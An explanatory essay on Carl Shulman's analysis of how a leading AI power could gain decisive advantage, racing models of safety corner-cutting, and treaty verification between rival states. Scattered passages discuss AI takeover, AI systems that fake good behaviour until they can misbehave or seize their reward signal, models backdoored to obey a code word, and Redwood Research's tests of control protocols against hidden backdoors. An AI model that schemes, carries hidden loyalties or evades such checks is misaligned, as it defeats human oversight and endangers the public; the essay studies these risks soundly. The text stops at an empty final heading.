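# Carl Shulman on how a leading AI power would bargain or dominate

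## Why does Shulman think a small lead in AI could become overwhelming power?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has written since 2009 about how advanced artificial intelligence would affect economies, military power and relations between states. His work on this consists of a few short papers, a mathematical model of an AI race, and several long podcast interviews from 2023 and 2024. His view of how a leading country or company would treat everyone else is spread across these sources rather than set out in any one of them.

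An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does most AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. The *leader* is the state, company or coalition ahead in advanced AI, and a *laggard* is one behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Shulman's co-authors, supplied two further terms. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and a *singleton* is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could be a state, an AI or a joint body. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend. An *AI takeover* is the overthrow of human governments by AI systems, through force or deceit. Shulman treats takeover as a different danger from domination by a human leader, although he expects the same rapid growth to contribute to both.

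### Months on the calendar, years of technology

In 2009, people worried about an intelligence explosion were debating whether governments could slow it down. Some wanted regulation to allow time to make the machines safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

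Two years later, he and Stuart Armstrong gave a step-by-step answer in an extended abstract. They wrote that drones and other automated weapons do not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can still defend itself or deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were worried about how quickly an intelligence explosion would produce new capabilities of every kind. A government might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and gain sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years. It could then use those systems to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals who were only months behind would then be many technological generations behind, and would stay there until their own explosions began.

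The argument relies on a lead of many generations of weapons. Shulman and Armstrong thought it unlikely that any one generation would beat the generation before it, but much more probable that a lead of many generations would let the leader safely disarm rivals that have nuclear weapons.

Suppose research becomes 20 times faster, and the leader reaches that speed six months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader has made ten years of progress at the old pace. The gap is the speed-up multiplied by the lead, so it shrinks if either is smaller. These figures and the others in this table are illustrations, not Shulman's estimates.

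| Speed-up of research | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 months of old-pace progress | 1 year | 4 years |
| 5 times | 5 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 20 times | 20 months | 10 years | 40 years |

The table assumes a constant speed-up. If the leader's pace is still rising when the rival arrives, the gap keeps widening for a while. If the leader has hit technical limits, the rival starts to catch up.

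Shulman and Armstrong looked at the history of the atomic bomb to judge whether a government could get months or years ahead in AI. The first five nuclear powers ran their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union, the quickest follower, took four years even with extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain, which came third, had been a formal partner in it. They argued that if the AI speed-up were large, gaps of this size would let the leader secure a monopoly on the technology and on military power, and that this would require far fewer resources and cause far fewer deaths than preserving the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 would have.

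Five cases of one technology are thin evidence, and the comparison with the bomb may overstate how long a lead in AI would last. As the two authors noted, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised plants, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. A laggard in AI might therefore catch up faster than the Soviet Union did.

### Robots and factories

Faster research has to turn into physical equipment before it can threaten anyone's army, and Shulman thinks many people fail to imagine how that would happen. He explained this step at length in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

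Shulman expected the gains to come first from software, because a better program runs at once on every chip its owner already has, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. He put the doubling time of software progress at about eight months, and expected it to fall to four months, then two, then towards one, as AI took over more of the research. Each doubling might need 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last, but the AI workforce would have doubled in the meantime, so the doublings would keep getting faster until the software approached the limits of the available hardware.

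At that point the owner of these systems has an enormous supply of expert labour but very few robots. Ordinary workers would do the physical work at first, taking instructions from an AI through a phone and headset. In 2023 the robot industry made hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry made more than 60 million vehicles on revenue of over two trillion dollars. Shulman calculated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for about a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times that size would make ten billion robots annually, and after that production would hardly depend on human physical labour.

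Shulman concluded that the robot population of such an industry would double in less than a year at first, and later in a matter of months. An industrial robot cost around $50,000, and he reckoned that one under expert AI control could do factory work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which would pay back the price in months. He did not treat that payback period as the doubling time, because when industry doubles that fast, a factory has to earn back most of its cost in one year instead of ten, which raises capital costs roughly tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages to offset the increase.

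Those figures are estimates based on 2023 prices, and nobody has run an economy this way. Shulman's main evidence that physics allows it is that some solar-powered bacteria double in a day. His industrial precedent is the American conversion to arms production in the Second World War, which took several years, though without AI managers at every stage.

In his second interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that if one major power missed this expansion, "it would be helpless before another one that had undergone it." He was discussing AI takeover, but the remark concerns governments that still believe they control their machines. The risk of being left helpless explains why they might authorise robot armies that they would otherwise fear.

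Shulman said more about the military side in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power, but he described how it could. In the 1991 Gulf War, he said, the coalition's casualty advantage was something like hundreds or 1,000 to one, and he credited much of that to guided munitions, a technological edge of only a few decades. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the war is weak evidence about deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

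Shulman's argument that a leading power could overcome nuclear deterrence rested mostly on quantity. A country whose industry had grown by several orders of magnitude could build thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. It could also send swarms of tiny drones behind a rival's lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Against a power one or two years behind, Shulman said, "it might be no contest", because the leader could disable the other side's forces without taking or inflicting significant casualties. That lead is longer than the few months that could suffice in the 2011 abstract, presumably because factories take longer to multiply than software.

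A leader might gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. Shulman argued that once machines build machines, the limit on industry is natural resources, and most of those lie outside any state's territory, in the oceans and in space. Equipment that doubles 12 times in a year grows 4,096-fold. By the time a rival one year behind had the same robots, the leader's robots could already occupy the Moon and the asteroids, and the rival would be too weak to dislodge them. Even if every state eventually had equally good AI, the leader could still hold those resources.

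Shulman said he thought a transition of broadly this kind was more likely than not to begin within 20 years.

### Where the argument could fail

Ideas leak to competitors, and software leaks more easily than most things. A laggard that steals the leader's best model, or hires people who know how it works, could cut a six-month lead to one month. In the example above, that would reduce the leader's advantage from ten years of progress to 20 months. Shulman and Armstrong described the outcome as a balance between the leader's internal growth and the diffusion of its technology to others, and gave the Soviet bomb as an example of espionage.

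Shulman's later interviews suggest a reply. Someone who steals the program doesn't get the computers. He told Patel that an AI research community with twice the computing power goes about twice as fast, so a laggard with fewer chips would fall behind again even with a stolen model. A thief also can't copy a factory or an occupied asteroid over the internet. This reply works well against a small country but is much weaker against a rival with a comparable stock of chips and a large manufacturing base, which is the case that matters most for great-power politics.

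Specialists in international security have not settled whether advanced AI would concentrate power in this way. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. In the second case, many weak actors would become dangerous, and a lead would provide much less safety than Shulman supposes.

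Physical bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the industrial half of the argument. Wiblin put one version of this objection to Shulman in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy that has to make computer chips might take years to double rather than months. If equipment doubles every month, a one-year head start gives the leader 4,096 times as much as its rival. If it doubles every six months, the leader has four times as much. If doubling takes three years, the leader has about 26 percent more, which is not enough to disarm a nuclear power.

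Shulman answered the objection that governments would block construction on such a scale by pointing to Dubai and to Chinese cities that were built very quickly. He argued that any place willing to permit the building could gain enormous profits and perhaps military dominance, which would put pressure on others to follow. He answered the objection that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns by saying that his case needs only AI as good as the best humans, in very large numbers. These replies address political resistance and doubts about superhuman genius better than they address doubts about supply chains. Shulman conceded to Patel that any input AI cannot supply eventually becomes a bottleneck, and that chip factories can take a long time to build.

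The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might give its first owner a weapon that overwhelms every defence, or a vast gain in productivity, but cautions that comparing it with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how immediate the effects would be. A delay would give rivals time to copy the technology, prepare, or threaten war while they still can.

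Leads might also be too short to matter. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of overall capability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line had scored 30, so a company can fall well behind and then catch up. Both firms are American, so their tie is poor evidence of the gap between states. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Public comparisons also leave out anything the companies have built but not released.

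A gap of months is consistent with Shulman's argument, which was always that months could be enough. But with a gap that short, the argument depends more on the speed-up that multiplies it. In 2023 he told Patel to watch for the point when AI's contribution to AI research starts to rival that of humans, raising researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 percent.

By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial amount of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents in October completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported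 that top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, while OpenAI still described humans as central to the work. These figures don't translate directly into a speed-up, because agents can finish half of a laboratory's short tasks and barely change its overall pace if everyone is waiting for the other half.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue against forecasts of a very fast takeoff. He compared the length of task that AI can finish 80 percent of the time inside the two companies with the length implied by popular benchmark extrapolations, and found the extrapolations too high by factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. This counts heavily against forecasts with near dates, but less against Shulman's argument, which is about what follows once AI does most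 of the research, whenever that happens.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI had taken over some components of the work. When AI barely speeds up research, a six-month lead amounts to about six months of progress at the usual pace, and laggards have little to fear from it.

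## Why would competitors in a race cut back on safety?

If a small lead can grow into overwhelming power, a developer that fears losing has a reason to skip any precaution that slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be, and careful teams progress more slowly.

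### How the model works

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, which stands for the talent, money and know-how that would set its speed if it took no precautions. The model draws c at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's level of safety determines the risk from that AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

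A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds the first working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is *enmity*, the amount a team loses when a rival wins instead. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, since full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. With µ = 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart, so dropping precautions will rarely change who wins. With µ = 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake a fully careful leader by taking no precautions.

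Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each win that it takes from a rival is worth the difference, es. The expected gain is ε × es/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Cutting safety pays for as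 long as the gain is bigger than the cost, and stops paying when

es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The 1/n in this calculation makes a crowded race dangerous. A team in a race of five expects another team to win four times out of five, and in those cases its own carelessness does it no harm.

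### What the teams know

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Each team sets s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Averaged over all possible winners, the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, so its payoff from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, but would lose the race if it went above Δ/e. With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader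 chooses 0.6. The runner-up would then get 0.3 whether it overtook or stayed second, so it has no reason to try.

The average probability of disaster in this case is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is at least e, it is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
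| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. But the risk falls under private information when µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

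In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

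Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the first row of the table, the risk rises when each team learns its own capability (private information) and rises again when it also learns its rivals' (public information). Whether public information is worse than private depends on enmity. In the last row, a team with private information never takes full precautions. Even at the highest possible capability, 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.67, because it can't tell whether its rival is weak. With public information, the leader knows when it is at least half a point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races, and then it takes full precautions. When µ and enmity are both high, private information is safer, because a dangerous race then requires every team to be weak, whereas under public information it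 requires only that the top two be close.

All this assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a quantity called decisiveness, which sets how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's chance of winning. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model approaches the 2013 model. They found public information more dangerous than private only when decisiveness was high. In their example, with two states and enmity of 0.9, public information became more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a state that is 0.1 points ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, and this reduces corner-cutting most when states are in a close public race.

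The 2013 warning about information therefore applies best to the last stretch of a race, when everyone can see what it takes to win. Early on, secrecy may do more harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the example of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans learned of their mistake in 1961, when they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model's predictions, so the cases don't test the model.

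### Room for caution

The formula s = Δ/e means that a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Shulman made a similar point without mathematics in his second 2023 interview with Patel, while explaining how distrustful governments might come to build robot armies. A country a year or two ahead, he said, "can hold back", because it still has time to spare. Once others caught up, he feared that governments would fall into the kind of thinking that has produced wars before and take the risk.

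He thought private companies within months of each other would be in a much worse position. Each could reason that if it refused a gamble, a competitor hardly any safer would take it. He concluded that governments must step in to prevent such a race.

To convert the formula roughly into years, suppose that full precautions would delay a project by two years. A country one year ahead of a rival can take half of them if e = 1, and all of them if e = 0.5. Enmity also depends on how bad losing would be. If Shulman is right that a state left behind would be helpless, losing would be very bad, so e is high and a given lead allows fewer precautions.

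*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a leader that behaves much as Shulman suggested. In one equilibrium, the trailing firm never pauses, while the leading firm races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind the leader can't win even by dropping all its precautions, so it poses no threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar result for moderately hostile rivals, among whom the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found conditions in which a leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard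 races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but a leader that holds back is relying on its rivals not to take more risks to catch up.

### Promising to share the winnings

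Enmity is probably the easiest of the model's quantities to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They did not model a promise by the winner to share its gains, but its effect follows from their payoffs. If the winner promises to make up half of a rival's loss, the rival's payoff from losing rises from 1 − e to 1 − e/2, which is the same as halving its enmity. For two teams with µ = 1 and public information, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. This is an inference from the model, not a claim by Shulman and his co-authors, and it holds only if rivals believe the promise while they are still choosing how careful to be.

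Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out a version of this for companies. Under a windfall clause, whoever wins donates a share, τ, of its enormous profits to good causes. The clause changes a firm's effective enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is the firm's enmity towards those causes, measured on the same scale as e. For two firms with µ = 2, e = 0.5, d = 0.4 and public information, pledging half the profits lowers effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.31 and the risk of disaster from 23 to 15 percent.

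In the same race, Bova and colleagues found that firms would do better to pledge everything than nothing, as long as d was at most about 0.4. They suggested that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signed. They also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but that finding covers only withdrawal before anyone has won. They noted that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. No court could stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage from breaking its pledge.

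### What the model leaves out

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop developing at any time but can't restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the technology reaches a certain level, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then have reason to stop too. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium if each firm has little enough trust that the other is rational.

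Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to pause and resume. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is possible when the danger is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can happen. Hidden progress inside companies makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Information therefore helps in these models but often hurts in the 2013 one, because the competitors learn different things. Knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has slowed down gives the team a reason to slow down too.

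The 2013 model also gives every team the same enmity. The argument for s = Δ/e depends on whether the runner-up would rather overtake or stay second, so the enmity in that formula is the runner-up's. A friendly leader will therefore cut back on safety if the runner-up is hostile enough. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy that minds disasters less, rather than another democracy. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, everyone invests less in safety and the risk goes up.

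In the model, everyone knows exactly how much risk comes with a given level of safety. Shulman didn't expect that in practice. He told Patel that a government might have to choose between leading scientists who disagreed, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, and Yann LeCun, who has generally dismissed it. Officials who cared only about outpacing foreign rivals might want to promote LeCun's view. A team that underestimates the danger would cut its precautions further than the model predicts.

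The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI. It allows for teams that dread disaster far more than defeat. At e = 0.1, for example, a team loses ten times as much from a disaster as from a rival's success. But the teams can't agree that nobody will build it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that option. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make each side prefer to pause, as long as it is sure that the other will. Roussel and colleagues also found that mutual pausing could be stable, but that racing dominated when two states were nearly level.

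Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a common limit on research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan attributes most of the speed to competition for commercial leadership. But he assumed how fast the companies would race and then set the strength of that competition to match, so the model attributes to competition whatever speed the other motives can't explain.

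In Gan's model, if only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry is much less safe than it would be under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were more hopeful about one firm acting alone, as long as its commitment to caution was credible. Gan also found that the race would disappear if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

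The teams in the 2013 model cannot bargain, although the paper says that better coordination might let them agree to leave the Nash equilibrium. *The IAEA Solution* adds such a deal, in which the laggard gives up one line of technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in other areas. The deal can sometimes enforce itself, but when being ahead is very valuable, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far apart the two sides are.

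## When could rivals agree to slow down and share the benefits?

In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power does not greatly threaten the others, because deterrence has been stable and nuclear states protect their allies. But a state that starts an intelligence explosion endangers everyone, either by losing control of its systems or by keeping control and becoming dominant. A treaty might prevent a race, allow stricter safety measures and share the benefits among all the powers.

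They also expected such a treaty to be harder to verify and enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member's territory. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high near-term risk, because the potential economic and medical gains from AI are so large.

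The history of arms control is not very encouraging. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, cited a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik also listed the biological weapons ban among successful bans, but its success is doubtful because the Soviet Union ran an illicit biological weapons programme that, as Shulman told Patel, employed something like 50,000 people.

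### What a deal is worth

In the same 2023 interview, Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10 percent, because he expected more time to prepare. These odds do not include domination by a human leader.

Shulman attributed the chance of avoiding takeover in roughly equal parts to safety work done in advance and to work done during a frightening final period of a few months or longer. In that period, people would have to get AI systems to finish the safety work while preventing them from seizing control. Extra time would be most valuable then. He said that taking one to three years instead of a few months would clearly be worthwhile if it averted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that only competition gave anyone a reason to hurry.

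The greater the risk that a race to advanced AI ends in disaster, the more rivals can gain from a deal that removes the risk. In an example with invented numbers, the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 and all go to the winner of the race. The leader wins nine times out of ten if there is no disaster, and a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. If racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, it is worth an average of 72 to the leader and 8 to the laggard. A deal that removed the danger would leave 100 to divide, so both sides would gain if the leader got more than 72 and the laggard more than 8.

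| Risk of disaster from racing | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard | Gain from a deal | Highest chance of betrayal the laggard can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 10% | 81 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 89.1 | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |

The last column assumes that the leader promises the laggard as much as it can, and that a betrayed laggard gets nothing. At a 20 percent risk, even an unreliable promise is better for the laggard than racing. At 1 percent, the laggard needs to be fairly sure that the leader will keep its promise, and the cost of inspections could use up the whole gain.

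Shulman feared that a deal would break down at about this point. Once the risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, he told Patel, people round it to zero and go ahead. He imagined governments agreeing to slow down because their AI systems plainly wanted to take over. Safety work would then stop the bad behaviour in most tests, though new tests would still turn up examples. As estimates of the risk fell, the agreement would be harder to keep if a government tended to resume development below some threshold. In the table, the only loss from a disaster is the benefits of AI. A government that also counted the deaths of its citizens would have reason to keep slowing down even when the risk of disaster was much lower.

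### Evidence of danger

Governments will not make sacrifices to avert a risk they don't believe in. Shulman compared the problem to climate change, where decades of research produced a firm scientific consensus and a good deal of action, though less than he thought optimal. For AI, he wanted experiments that would catch systems seeking control of their own reward signal, or behaving well only until they had a chance to misbehave.

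Such evidence would make each government more willing to slow down and lead it to expect its rival to do the same. Shulman said a government can see the situation in which its rival is deciding, even though it can't read the rival's mind. But a deceptive AI would try to pass these tests, and researchers can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to use simulations or smaller temptations.

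This argument may seem to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which more information often made the race more dangerous. But that information was about capability, whereas Shulman's experiments would correct mistakes about the risk itself. Suppose two teams have µ = 1, e = 0.5 and no information about capability. If they judge the danger correctly, they take full precautions. If both believe that the chance of disaster is only four-fifths of what it really is, the same reasoning leads them to cut their safety level to 0.75, and the actual risk rises from zero to 25 percent. (This is an extension of the model, not a result that Shulman and his co-authors published.)

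Two governments could therefore become more careful if they learn how dangerous AI is, but less careful if they learn that they are nearly tied. Ideally, inspectors would report on danger and compliance without revealing who is ahead. Evidence can also reduce caution if it shows that the danger is smaller than governments had feared. Shulman accepted this, and wanted governments to know when the risk really was low.

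Shulman expected mutual transparency and repeated tit-for-tat to help sustain a deal once it was running. Each side keeps to the limits while it sees the other doing so, and responds if the other stops. This works only if neither side can win between checks. During an intelligence explosion, even a month of undetected cheating could give the cheater a large lead, so annual inspections would be of little use.

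A government can impose limits on closely matched companies in one country or alliance. Shulman suggested requiring companies to pass a government safety inspection before starting a training run that exceeds earlier ones by more than a set amount. But he warned that officials might set the standard too low because they were worried about foreign rivals.

### When the laggard can't check

Shulman said in his second 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that the hardest case comes early, when one state or company has a significant lead. The two sides are negotiating a deal to apply safety standards to further AI work and share the proceeds. The laggard has little ability to assess the leader's AI for itself. It could learn more from the trained model, but the leader may refuse to hand the model over because it provides much of the leader's bargaining power.

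Even a lagging rival that obtained the model could not be sure whose interests it would serve. Developers can train an AI to behave normally until it receives a particular code word, and then to act for someone else. Shulman compared this to Windows. If it contained backdoors for the CIA, Russian or Chinese experts might find one and stop trusting Windows, but they couldn't reliably find them all.

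Governments have the same problem with their own suppliers. A contractor could build a secret password into military AI, and the armed forces would then answer to the contractor. Shulman therefore thought governments should want ways to detect or disable hidden loyalties, whether or not they planned to sign a treaty. The same methods would let the members of a joint international project check that its AI was not secretly loyal to one of them.

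His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and retrain the model from scratch to see whether they got the same result. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source programs whose code anyone can read. Full records would still help, since a cheat would have more chances to make a mistake. But in the hard case, the leader is unlikely to share those records.

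Wiblin also raised the idea of an AI adviser that the United States and China would both trust. Shulman said this would be relatively easy with mature technology, because each side could train its own adviser. Early on, though, the laggard can't build one as good as the leader's. One remedy is to have people each side trusts help build and audit the system. Another is to have the laggard's weaker AI cross-examine the leader's stronger one, since checking an argument can be easier than finding it. Strict rules, such as registering predictions before an experiment and filming the work, would also make lies harder to sustain.

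Shulman claimed only that cross-examination might close the gap on some critical questions. As early evidence he mentioned work by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures to keep the backdoors from getting through. The procedures helped somewhat but were not perfect. Even better procedures could only test the answers the leader's AI gives, so they could miss a second project that this AI has no information about.

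METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a small-scale example of verification by an outsider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A competitor reading the assessment therefore has to trust METR for much of it. Rival states could use an intermediary in the same way only if both trusted it.

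### Threats of sabotage

The terms a lagging state can demand depend on what it could do without a deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it could easily sabotage the leader's AI project. They expect rivals to try this before the project succeeds, because a state close to superintelligence threatens them whether or not it can control the technology. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

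Rivals could start with espionage and then secretly corrupt training data or degrade training runs. If that failed, they could hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A leader has reason to accept them, since they can show that a data centre is only running consumer services. AI inspectors might examine code on site and report only whether the project complied, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. In the invented example with a 20 percent risk, sabotage that evened the odds would make racing worth 40 to each side. The laggard could then hold out for at least 40 instead of 8.

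The 2011 abstract provides the basis for a reply. A rival can't sabotage an intelligence explosion it hasn't noticed, and Shulman expected the early gains to come from better software on chips the leader already owned. From outside, a data centre doing that research might look much like one serving customers. Missile strikes on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which makes the threat of them less believable, while a cyberattack may delay the leader only until it repairs the damage. The leader can also sabotage its rival, and may have better hackers.

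Sabotage is therefore more convincing as a way to delay a leader than to stop one, and it works only while the leader is still vulnerable. The laggard would do best to bargain early, but Shulman expected clear evidence of danger, and the political will that comes with it, to arrive late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the standoff must be deliberately maintained, including through a shared understanding of how each side would escalate, and they don't expect it to last for decades. Shulman and Armstrong mentioned that powers that had gained a decisive advantage from early AI could instead use it to enforce safety rules, but by then the laggard would have nothing left to bargain with.

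### When to pause

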